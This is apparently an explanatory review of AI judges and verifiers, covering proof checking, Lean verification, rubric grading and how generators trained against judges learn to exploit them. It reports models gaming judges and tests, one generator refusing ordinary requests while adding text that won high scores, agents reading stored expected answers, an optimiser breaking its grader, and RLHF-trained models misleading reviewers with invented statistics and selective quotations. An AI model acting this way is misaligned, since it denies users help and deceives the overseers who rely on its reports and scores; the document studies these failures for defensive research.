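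Even experts miss such gaps. One problem in the benchmark Hard2Verify concerns a large rectangle divided into smaller ones so that no point is a corner of three of them. A model's solution wrongly assumed that every cut runs all the way across, leaving parallel strips. A square cut in half horizontally, with only its lower half then cut in two vertically, is a counterexample. It obeys the rule, yet the vertical cut stops in the middle of the square. The rest of the proof relied on the strips, so it failed, but the benchmark's expert annotators had marked every step correct. Nie and colleagues relabelled five of the benchmark's 42 supposedly valid solutions as invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

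### Proposing errors and voting on them

Nie and colleagues designed their method for research problems where valid proofs are rare and experts have little time. The judge filters the candidates, and an expert reviews whatever it passes. Two rates describe the filter:

- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid proofs that the judge rejects, or one minus the true positive rate.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs that the judge rejects, or one minus the false positive rate.

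The method limits the false negative rate (the share of valid proofs rejected) to a level such as 5%, and maximizes the true negative rate (the share of invalid proofs rejected) within that limit. The limit is one-sided, so invalid proofs can still get through, and the expert has to catch them. In ordinary best-of-n, rejecting a correct candidate often just means making another attempt, but in research it may mean losing the only valid proof.

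If p is the share of candidates that are valid, the number of candidates the expert reads for each valid proof found is, on average,

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

which is the inverse of the precision ceiling. With p at 5% and no judge, the expert reads 20. A judge with an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 36% reduces this to about 14, and raising the TNR to 58% reduces it to about nine.

The method relies on the idea that checking one specific complaint is easier than finding an error somewhere in a long proof:

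1. A model splits the proof into two consecutive parts and splits each part again, unless it is too simple to divide. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven pieces.
2. The proposer, a model that sees the full proof each time, lists possible errors in each piece and explains how they would invalidate the proof.
3. The validator, usually the same model with different instructions, examines one proposed error at a time and labels it substantial, minor or not real. It votes 16 times on each.
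4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any proposed error received. The judge rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

If three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 14 "substantial" votes out of 16, the score is 14/16. The number of proposed errors doesn't matter, since one real error is enough to invalidate a proof.

### Results on research problems

FirstProof-Eval contains 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems, most written by AI systems and the rest by people. Humans labeled 35 of the solutions valid and 59 invalid. Nie and colleagues used fairly weak judges to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge to solve, and gave them no reference solutions. The table shows the TNR under three limits on the FNR.

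| Judge and method | FNR of 0% | FNR up to 5% | FNR up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, one verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 16 votes on the whole proof | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, proposer and validator | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with a trained validator | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, one verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
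| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes on the whole proof | 19.1% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, proposer and validator | 33.9% | 60.0% | 65.4% |

A zero means that a single verdict rejected too many valid proofs to meet the limit, so the researchers counted it as rejecting nothing. With GPT-OSS-120B and a 5% limit, about 38 of the 59 invalid proofs would reach the expert under voting, 25 with the proposer and validator, and 22 after training. The figures for an FNR of zero are unstable, and GPT-5-mini's 33.9% has a standard deviation of 25.5 points across repeated draws of the votes.

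Extra computation helped only up to a point. Under the 5% limit, GPT-OSS-120B's true negative rate stayed at 35.6% when the number of votes on whole proofs rose from 16 to 64. Most of the benefit of splitting proofs into smaller pieces came in the first two rounds of splits.

More votes on each proposed error helped mainly when the limit on the FNR was strict. When no valid proof could be rejected (an FNR of zero), going from 10 to 30 votes raised the TNR from 38.7% to 56.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5-mini. This is probably because the threshold must then be above the scores of all 35 valid proofs, so a high vote count on just one of them, by chance, can raise the threshold for every proof.

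Rejecting a proof whenever any of 16 votes went against it exceeded even the 10% limit with both judges. NVIDIA's olympiad system could use this rule because it started with hundreds of candidates per problem.

The rates in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the rates. In a separate test on Putnam competition problems, they chose the threshold in advance, using 100 other valid solutions. They could be 90% confident that the FNR was at most 5% only if the threshold rejected no more than one of the 100. With the threshold set this way, GPT-OSS-120B rejected two of 50 valid test solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Voting on whole solutions could meet the same requirement only by accepting every solution.

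FirstProof-Eval is too small to give that level of confidence, even if a judge accepted every valid proof in it. A judge that rejects 5% of valid proofs would still accept all 35 about 17% of the time.

Nie and colleagues also used the method with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints. It found mistakes in all of them, which human experts confirmed, but the papers' main conclusions held after revision. In another paper, on a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 50 years, the method found an error that people and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The researchers don't report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss, which would matter to anyone with little time for reviewing.

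### When a program checks the proof

Software checks a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). This shows whether the conclusion follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

Suppose someone wants a theorem about odd primes but writes "for every even prime greater than 2" by mistake. No such number exists, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. In best-of-n, every candidate is an attempt to prove this same faulty statement, so generating more candidates only makes it more likely that one passes.

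The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how people can check both parts. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) followed a day later and certified the proof on four grounds:

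1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
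4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs did most of this work, but a human had to judge whether the formal statement captures the Riemann hypothesis. That was easier because the statement was older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the project that formalised it.

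Many AI-written proofs haven't had the same scrutiny. The four criteria come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. It discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code, and warns that nobody had yet systematically checked them against these criteria. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, notes that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the originals.

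A Lean proof can also cover less than the papers released with it. When an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026, the Lean proof established that one counterexample exists. It did not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

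The checkers themselves can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs found in 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug without being asked to, but wrote a new checker partly out of worry that one might. The new checker comes with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. Another, nanoda, processed the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

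### Choosing among open-ended answers

Most questions that people ask a model have neither a formal statement nor an answer key. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria like those that agents wrote for patches. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) tested best-of-n with rubrics on 200 medical and 200 science questions. Two small models wrote the candidates. Two judges each read one candidate at a time with the question's rubric and scored it from 0 to 100.

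A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected answer on each criterion from 0 to 10. The answer's score is a weighted combination of these grades, much as it was for patches, but with partial credit, so a grade of 4 counts for 0.4 of the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer with those faults loses points.

Selecting among four candidates raised the score by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 over a single answer, and selecting among 40 raised it by an average of 17.2. Selection helped in all 32 combinations of generator, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average candidate scored about the same regardless of how many there were, so the gains came from selection.

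Selecting among unfinished answers was less reliable. In one test, the judge scored partial answers line by line, and the generator continued only the highest-scoring ones. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 with a single uninterrupted answer, 40.5 when the judge kept one of four continuations at a time, and 51.0 when it kept five of 20.

### Grading one AI judge with another

The judges had the same rubrics as the final grader, and one judge, GPT-OSS-20B, belongs to the same model family as the grader. The experiment therefore shows that one language model can pick answers that another will score highly under a shared rubric. It did not test whether doctors or scientists would also find those answers better, or how well the judges would choose without a rubric, which they usually wouldn't have when a user asks a new question.

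Errors that the judge and grader share, such as overrating confident wording, can inflate the measured gain. Suppose that quality, the shared errors and the judge's own errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the shared errors have half the variance of quality. A third of the measured gain would then be error, whatever the number of candidates. That would be 5.7 of the 17.2 points, and no one could detect this from the grader's scores. The true proportion is unknown. The steady rise from four to 40 candidates doesn't rule out over-optimisation by human standards either.

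Adding more models to the reference doesn't necessarily solve this. The same researchers measured the accuracy of judges used in training against the majority verdict of three stronger models, one of which was GPT-OSS-120B, the final grader.

Nie and colleagues report that models voting on whole proofs ranked an invalid proof as worse than a valid one 68% of the time, while models voting on individual complaints ranked a substantial error above a harmless one 90% of the time. They present this as evidence that complaints are easier to judge than whole proofs. But humans decided which proofs were valid, whereas GPT-6 Astra decided which errors were substantial, so some of the difference may come from models agreeing with one another.

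### What counts as correct when experts disagree

Whether an error matters depends partly on the purpose of the answer. Nie and colleagues point out that a slip harmless in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in a production system. Experts can also apply different standards to the same work. In METR's study, software maintainers rejected some human patches that their projects had already merged.

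A rubric lets experts settle some of these disagreements before anyone sees an answer, but it can't remove a disagreement about priorities. Two doctors writing a rubric for a question about back pain might agree on two criteria, warning signs and exercise advice, and on how well each answer meets them. If one doctor weights warning signs 5 and exercise advice 2, and the other reverses the weights, they may still rank the answers differently.

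| Answer | Credit for warning signs | Credit for exercise advice | Score with weights 5 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The best answer depends on whose view of how much each criterion counts the judge uses, and a more accurate judge wouldn't change that. A developer has to decide how much each criterion counts or let the user decide.

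The wording of a criterion also leaves room for disagreement. For example, a rubric might require advice to seek urgent care, and an answer might say only that the symptoms could mean a heart attack, which needs treatment within the hour. A strict reader would say the advice is missing, while a lenient one would say the answer clearly implies it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tests for this by instructing a judge to apply stricter or more lenient standards of evidence and checking whether its verdicts change.

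ResearchQA, a benchmark covering 75 academic fields, takes its rubric criteria from published survey articles, which makes it possible to grade many answers without having an expert write a rubric for each question. But these rubrics can miss whatever the surveys left out, and a generator trained on rubric scores may learn to exploit the gaps.

To test whether a judge's choices are better by human standards, experts can compare its choice with a randomly picked candidate for each question in a sample, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the judge's choice on 60% of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about seven points, which is small enough to distinguish the result from the 50% expected by chance.

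Having two experts review each pair independently also shows how much they disagree. If they agree on 75% of pairs, a judge that agrees with each expert on 74% is about as close to them as they are to each other, so counting the other 26% as errors would be misleading. Pairs where both experts prefer the random candidate are stronger evidence that the judge made a mistake.

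## Generators that learn to exploit their judge

The tests described so far measure a judge on candidates from a fixed generator. Training the generator on the judge's scores changes its outputs, so the judge's error rates measured beforehand may no longer hold. Judge exploitation occurs when this training leads the generator to produce outputs that score well because of the judge's errors. Selection alone can also cause over-optimisation, but it doesn't change the generator.

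### How training finds a judge's errors

Most of the experiments below train the generator with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the generator writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied which of a judge's errors a generator learns to exploit. The judges compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer, and some accepted responses that contained no mathematics. The untrained generator, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote such responses. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers, about one in 9,200, fitted any of 14 known patterns. At that rate, 100 candidates would include one about 1% of the time, so a developer using best-of-n might never notice the problem.

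Training can make such a rare output common. An output that starts at one in 10,000 responses would make up more than half of them after 14 updates if each update doubled its odds. But the generator must already produce it at least occasionally. When Lyu and colleagues trained without first raising the patterns' frequency, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

They therefore fine-tuned the generator on a small share of each pattern before training it against the judge. Exploitation then appeared in 12 of 33 runs. The pattern that took over first was the one with the highest exposure, the number of rewards it could expect per training step:

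exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × judge's false positive rate for it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first should take over sooner, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it. In all 12 runs, the first pattern to take over had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false positive rate in only six. A developer who audits only the judge could therefore prepare for the wrong error.

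All the exploitation happened on hard problems. GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a reward counts for more when few answers in the group earn one. A bad answer gets an adjusted reward of about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six accepted.

Training can also move a generator further from its starting model than any practical amount of selection can. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K against judges that saw no reference answer. In two runs against a 7-billion-parameter judge, the generator's KL divergence from its starting model was between 13.5 and 15.8 by the time the judge's false positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need between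 2 million and 20 million attempts per problem to reach the same divergence. Training typically took about 45 steps of 64 answers each, or fewer than 3,000 answers in total. Equal divergence doesn't mean that training and selection make the same outputs more likely.

### A jump from 5% to 95%

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a case by accident while training four models on four mixtures of tasks, 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against the reference answers. GPT-4o also scored the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. Around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

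The sudden jump made Su suspicious, and a check against the reference answers confirmed that it wasn't real. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% of all the answers contained the reference answer. That was down from 8.0% before training, so the model had learned no new facts. Of the answers the judge accepted, 85% lacked the reference answer. Su doesn't explain why the judged accuracy was so much lower in this sample than on the training curve.

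Repeating the judgement didn't help. Over five runs, GPT-4o gave 95–97% of the answers the same grade every time, so a majority vote would have confirmed the mistakes.

The model's answers had become longer and more heavily formatted. To test whether the formatting had raised its scores, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then had them judged again. Scores for the models that hadn't exploited the judge rose by 7 to 13 points. The exploiting model gained 10 points on SimpleQA and lost 4 on HotpotQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the exploiting model lost slightly on both, while the others gained 12 to 17 points. Formatting probably explains much of the original jump, but the test isn't conclusive, because a capable model may correct a wrong answer while reformatting it.

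Su then replaced the judge's long instructions with a few lines asking whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and reports no exploitation in many later runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only one of the 12 runs that trained against the old judge had exploited it. At that rate, another 12 runs would show no exploitation about a third of the time even if the new judge were no better.

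### Outputs that fooled other judges

Reference answers exposed the problem in Su's case, but tasks such as creative writing have none, so researchers often use a stronger model to check the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9, and then trained generators against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored directly.

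On a fixed set of answers, judges with and without reasoning showed similar agreement with the reference judge: 85.9 out of 100 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, and 87.8 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without it. But when generators were trained against judges without reasoning, they eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Generators trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high scores from the reference judge too. They improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

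Only when the researchers read the outputs did they find that one of the generators, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to rate the refusals as correct. All 100 outputs they inspected did this. The researchers had already told the judge to look for manipulative content, and revising the instructions to target this specific behaviour didn't stop the generator from fooling the reference judge.

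The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. The same generator scored 89.6% on the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. That was above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The questions and scoring method also differed from those in training. The generators based on two other models scored lower on the benchmark, so this degree of transfer isn't inevitable.

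Reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they had learned from the scores alone, the scores the reference judge gave fell during training, as they had with judges that didn't reason. One possible explanation is that judges that learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning also inherited its weaknesses. A generator that exploited those judges would then exploit the reference judge too, so the reference judge would no longer be an independent check.

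Wang also tested whether exploits transfer by giving a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The transfer score runs from 0, where the Llama judge's false positive rate doesn't increase, to 1, where it accepts every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 or less. Those that had fooled the two larger ones scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although a few of these were correct answers that the grading program had misread. A second judge may therefore catch exploits of a weak judge more reliably than exploits of a strong one.

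### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A generator can also earn a high score that the rubric justifies but a good reader wouldn't give. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separate this problem from errors by the judge. At Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in another.

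To detect judge errors, they had three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three models reject / weight of all new credits

Requiring all three to reject a credit makes this a cautious estimate. The table shows how the rate changed.

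| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the new things the generator was learning to get credit for were wrong by the panel's standard. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The generator trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

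The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or covered the right topic but not the specific point.

The researchers then looked for gaps in the rubrics themselves by comparing answers from the medical generator trained with the stronger judge to those from the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

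The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on being correct or avoiding a fault. A longer answer can therefore gain points by including more while losing few for false claims. Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward the longer answer.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the generator with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each training set-up only once. The judges without rubrics are language models too, although the panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

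### Exploitation without retraining

A system can exploit its judge even if no model's parameters change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on agents that review contracts and code. A second model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions, tests the new version and keeps it if the score doesn't fall.

For each contract clause, human reviewers had recorded whether it broke the rules, which words were at fault and why. A language model judged whether the agent's explanation matched the reviewer's. The optimiser found that this judge favoured certain terms and instructed the agent to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding faulty clauses didn't change.

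The human labels exposed the problem because they gave a second measure of the same work that didn't depend on the judge's preferences in wording. If the reasoning had improved that much, the agent should also have found faults more accurately. Each set of clauses scored this way had fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gain of 57 points.

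### Whether a stronger judge is enough

A natural response to these cases is to use a better judge. Wang's experiments are a good test of this because GSM8K problems have known correct answers, so measuring the results doesn't require another language model. The table shows results for a generator with half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps, on 200 problems held out of training.

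| Judge used in training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Within each family, the larger judge did less harm, but the three largest judges gave quite different results, so size alone is a poor predictor of harm. Even the best judge only prevented a decline. When Wang rewarded a larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, for correct answers, it gained 5.4 points. When the best judge supplied the reward instead, the generator finished where it started, at 61%. These judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, and all the models were small.

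A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was right 97.9% of the time with the model it was fine-tuned from, which was right 93.3% of the time. On hard problems, generators exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one of three. Fine-tuning had improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it more likely to accept some of the patterns that the generators could learn.

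Mahmoud and colleagues give the best evidence for stronger judges, since theirs kept the exploitation rate low throughout training. Liu and colleagues' results make such evidence harder to trust. Their larger judges without reasoning only delayed the decline, and their reasoning judges appeared to prevent it until someone read the outputs. A better judge usually reduces the exploitation that other measures can detect, but it may also leave the generator with only exploits that work on other strong judges, which are the hardest to find.

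### Remedies and their limits

The most common safeguard is to hold something back from training, but what this can detect depends on what is held back. Testing on new problems with the same judge can reveal that a generator has memorised its training problems, but not that it has learned to exploit the judge, because the exploit works on new problems too. In Su's experiment, the false gain appeared even on SimpleQA, which was held out from training.

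A held-out judge is more useful, especially if it comes from a different model family and played no part in training the first judge. It can still share the first judge's weaknesses, as GPT-4.1 did. Asking it for an overall preference without the rubric can expose gaps in the rubric. If some of the problems have reference answers, checking against those is safer than asking another model. If none do, people need to read a sample of outputs. Anyone who read the responses to story requests would have noticed the refusals that Liu and colleagues found.

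Developers can also update the judge once they find an exploit. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. The generator still exploited the judge in all four. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally dominated, another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

Retraining the judge on the generator's latest outputs is a broader fix. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge and generator that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them. For rubrics, the equivalent is to revise the criteria during training and add penalties for faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that both can reduce exploitation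 but neither directly detects it.

Deterministic checks are fixed rules that a program applies, so persuasive wording has no effect on them. In Wahi's system, these checks run before a model reviews a proposed change to the instructions, and the model can't overrule a rejection. The system then tests the new instructions and restores the old ones if the score drops. In about 50 rounds, these safeguards stopped 13 changes. Six of those had passed the model's review but lowered the score when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. However, testing with the same judge can't catch a change that raises the score by exploiting that judge, such as the jump from 23.1% to 80.0%.

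Wahi also plants test cases that no honest agent could pass. The idea came by accident, after some agents scored 47 out of 47 on a set that included a faulty case with an absurd required answer. They had found the expected answers in stored files, and without access to those files the score was 68.1%. A planted case can reveal this kind of cheating even if nobody knows how it works, but an agent that cheats selectively could escape detection.

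Fixed rules can have faults too. In an early version of Wahi's system, a model rated code from 1 to 5, and a program replaced any rating it couldn't read with a 3. The optimiser then deleted the rating criteria from the model's instructions, which made every rating unreadable. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken instructions.

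The remaining option is to limit how much the generator can adapt, commonly by penalising its KL divergence from the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and none prevented exploitation. Wahi limits how many changes the optimiser can make at once and how often it can revise a rejected change, partly because it learns more about what the reviewer will accept from each rejection.

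Stopping training early can work, but the right time to stop varies widely. The false positive rate rose sharply within 50 steps in most of Wang's experiments, at around step 400 in Su's run, and after at least 700 steps with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges. The training judge's score can't be used to tell when to stop, because it keeps rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. At intervals during training, they show the generator the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the generator would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

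gap = average per token of log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question and rubric)

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the generator learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. When the gap stops closing, training has probably stopped helping. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weaker judge, this happened well before training ended, while the judge's own score was still rising. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

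## Whether optimised answers are harder for people to check

A person usually reads the selected answer along with the generator's argument for it, such as the steps of a solution or the comments in a program. The judge may have preferred that argument partly because it sounded right. Any explanation the judge adds about its choice is separate from this argument.

Selection can make errors harder to spot if the judge and the reader tend to miss the same ones. Suppose all 16 candidates for a hard problem are wrong. Each has a 10% chance of containing a well-hidden error, which readers miss 80% of the time. They miss other errors 30% of the time. A reader who sees a random candidate therefore accepts it 35% of the time. If the judge always picks a candidate with a well-hidden error when there is one, the reader accepts the selected answer 71% of the time, even though the generator hasn't changed.

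Real AI judges may share human readers' weaknesses less than this. Most of the evidence on human readers comes from training a generator rather than selecting among its outputs.

### People reviewing answers before and after training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the original model is trained on the reward model's scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing to people.

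In one task, the generator answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers hired 35 reviewers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. Reviewers could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, the generator wrote programs for competition-style problems. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program, and could write and run their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output was generated before or after training.

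The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. The task-specific reward imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one came from user preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that reviewers accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken | Rise in approval |
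|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Approval, the share of all outputs that reviewers judged correct, rose in all three cases, although the models barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With models trained on the task-specific reward, reviewers choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

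This matters for anyone who relies on human review as the last safeguard. Suppose half the answers are correct and reviewers accept 70% of those. If they also accept 41.0% of wrong answers, 63% of the answers they approve are correct. That share falls to 52% if they accept 65.1% of wrong answers.

Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training, yet nine of the ten made more mistakes.

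Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to learn what had misled them. Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to defending the other, which alerted reviewers to the error. The trained model argued consistently, selected quotations that fitted its answer and invented plausible statistics. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so reviewers relied more on testing. In one example, a wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but a reviewer saw the mistake because the code was clearly organised. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the reviewer wrote.

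To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models using a reward based on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, which left many reviewers unsure. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused most of the problem.

The experiment tested training, not best-of-n, and its generators were 7-billion-parameter models that are now old. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate hurried reviewers. The general reward is closer to common practice, and its effect was about as large as the task-specific reward's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tasks. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose above 80%, while vague wording,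 empty rhetoric, unsupported claims and selectively true statements became more common.

### One persuasive adviser or two opponents

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-n to make arguments more persuasive. Their readers answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. GPT-4-Turbo, which could see the story, wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, selected the version it judged most likely to persuade a reader.

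With one-sided advice, a single adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In a debate, two copies of the model defended opposite answers and could attack each other's claims. Both formats ran for three rounds with the same total word limit. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and readers knew to trust only those.

| Help given to the reader | Human readers | AI readers |
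|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then varied the number of versions to choose from, using GPT-4-Turbo as the reader. With one adviser, choosing from more versions made the reader less accurate, because it helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the model already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve its arguments for wrong ones. In debates, choosing from more versions made the reader more accurate, because both sides became more persuasive but the side with the right answer gained more.

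The human readers' mistakes help explain why having an opponent mattered. Readers chose the wrong answer in 22% of one-sided cases and 12% of debates, and the researchers reviewed every mistake. In 74% of the one-sided mistakes, the reader had failed to get crucial evidence from the adviser. The adviser quoted real passages that supported the wrong answer and left out the ones that contradicted it. The reader couldn't tell whether contrary evidence was missing from the story or only from the adviser's account. An opponent has a reason to quote that evidence, and a more persuasive opponent is better at finding it. Readers of debates most often went wrong because the side with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

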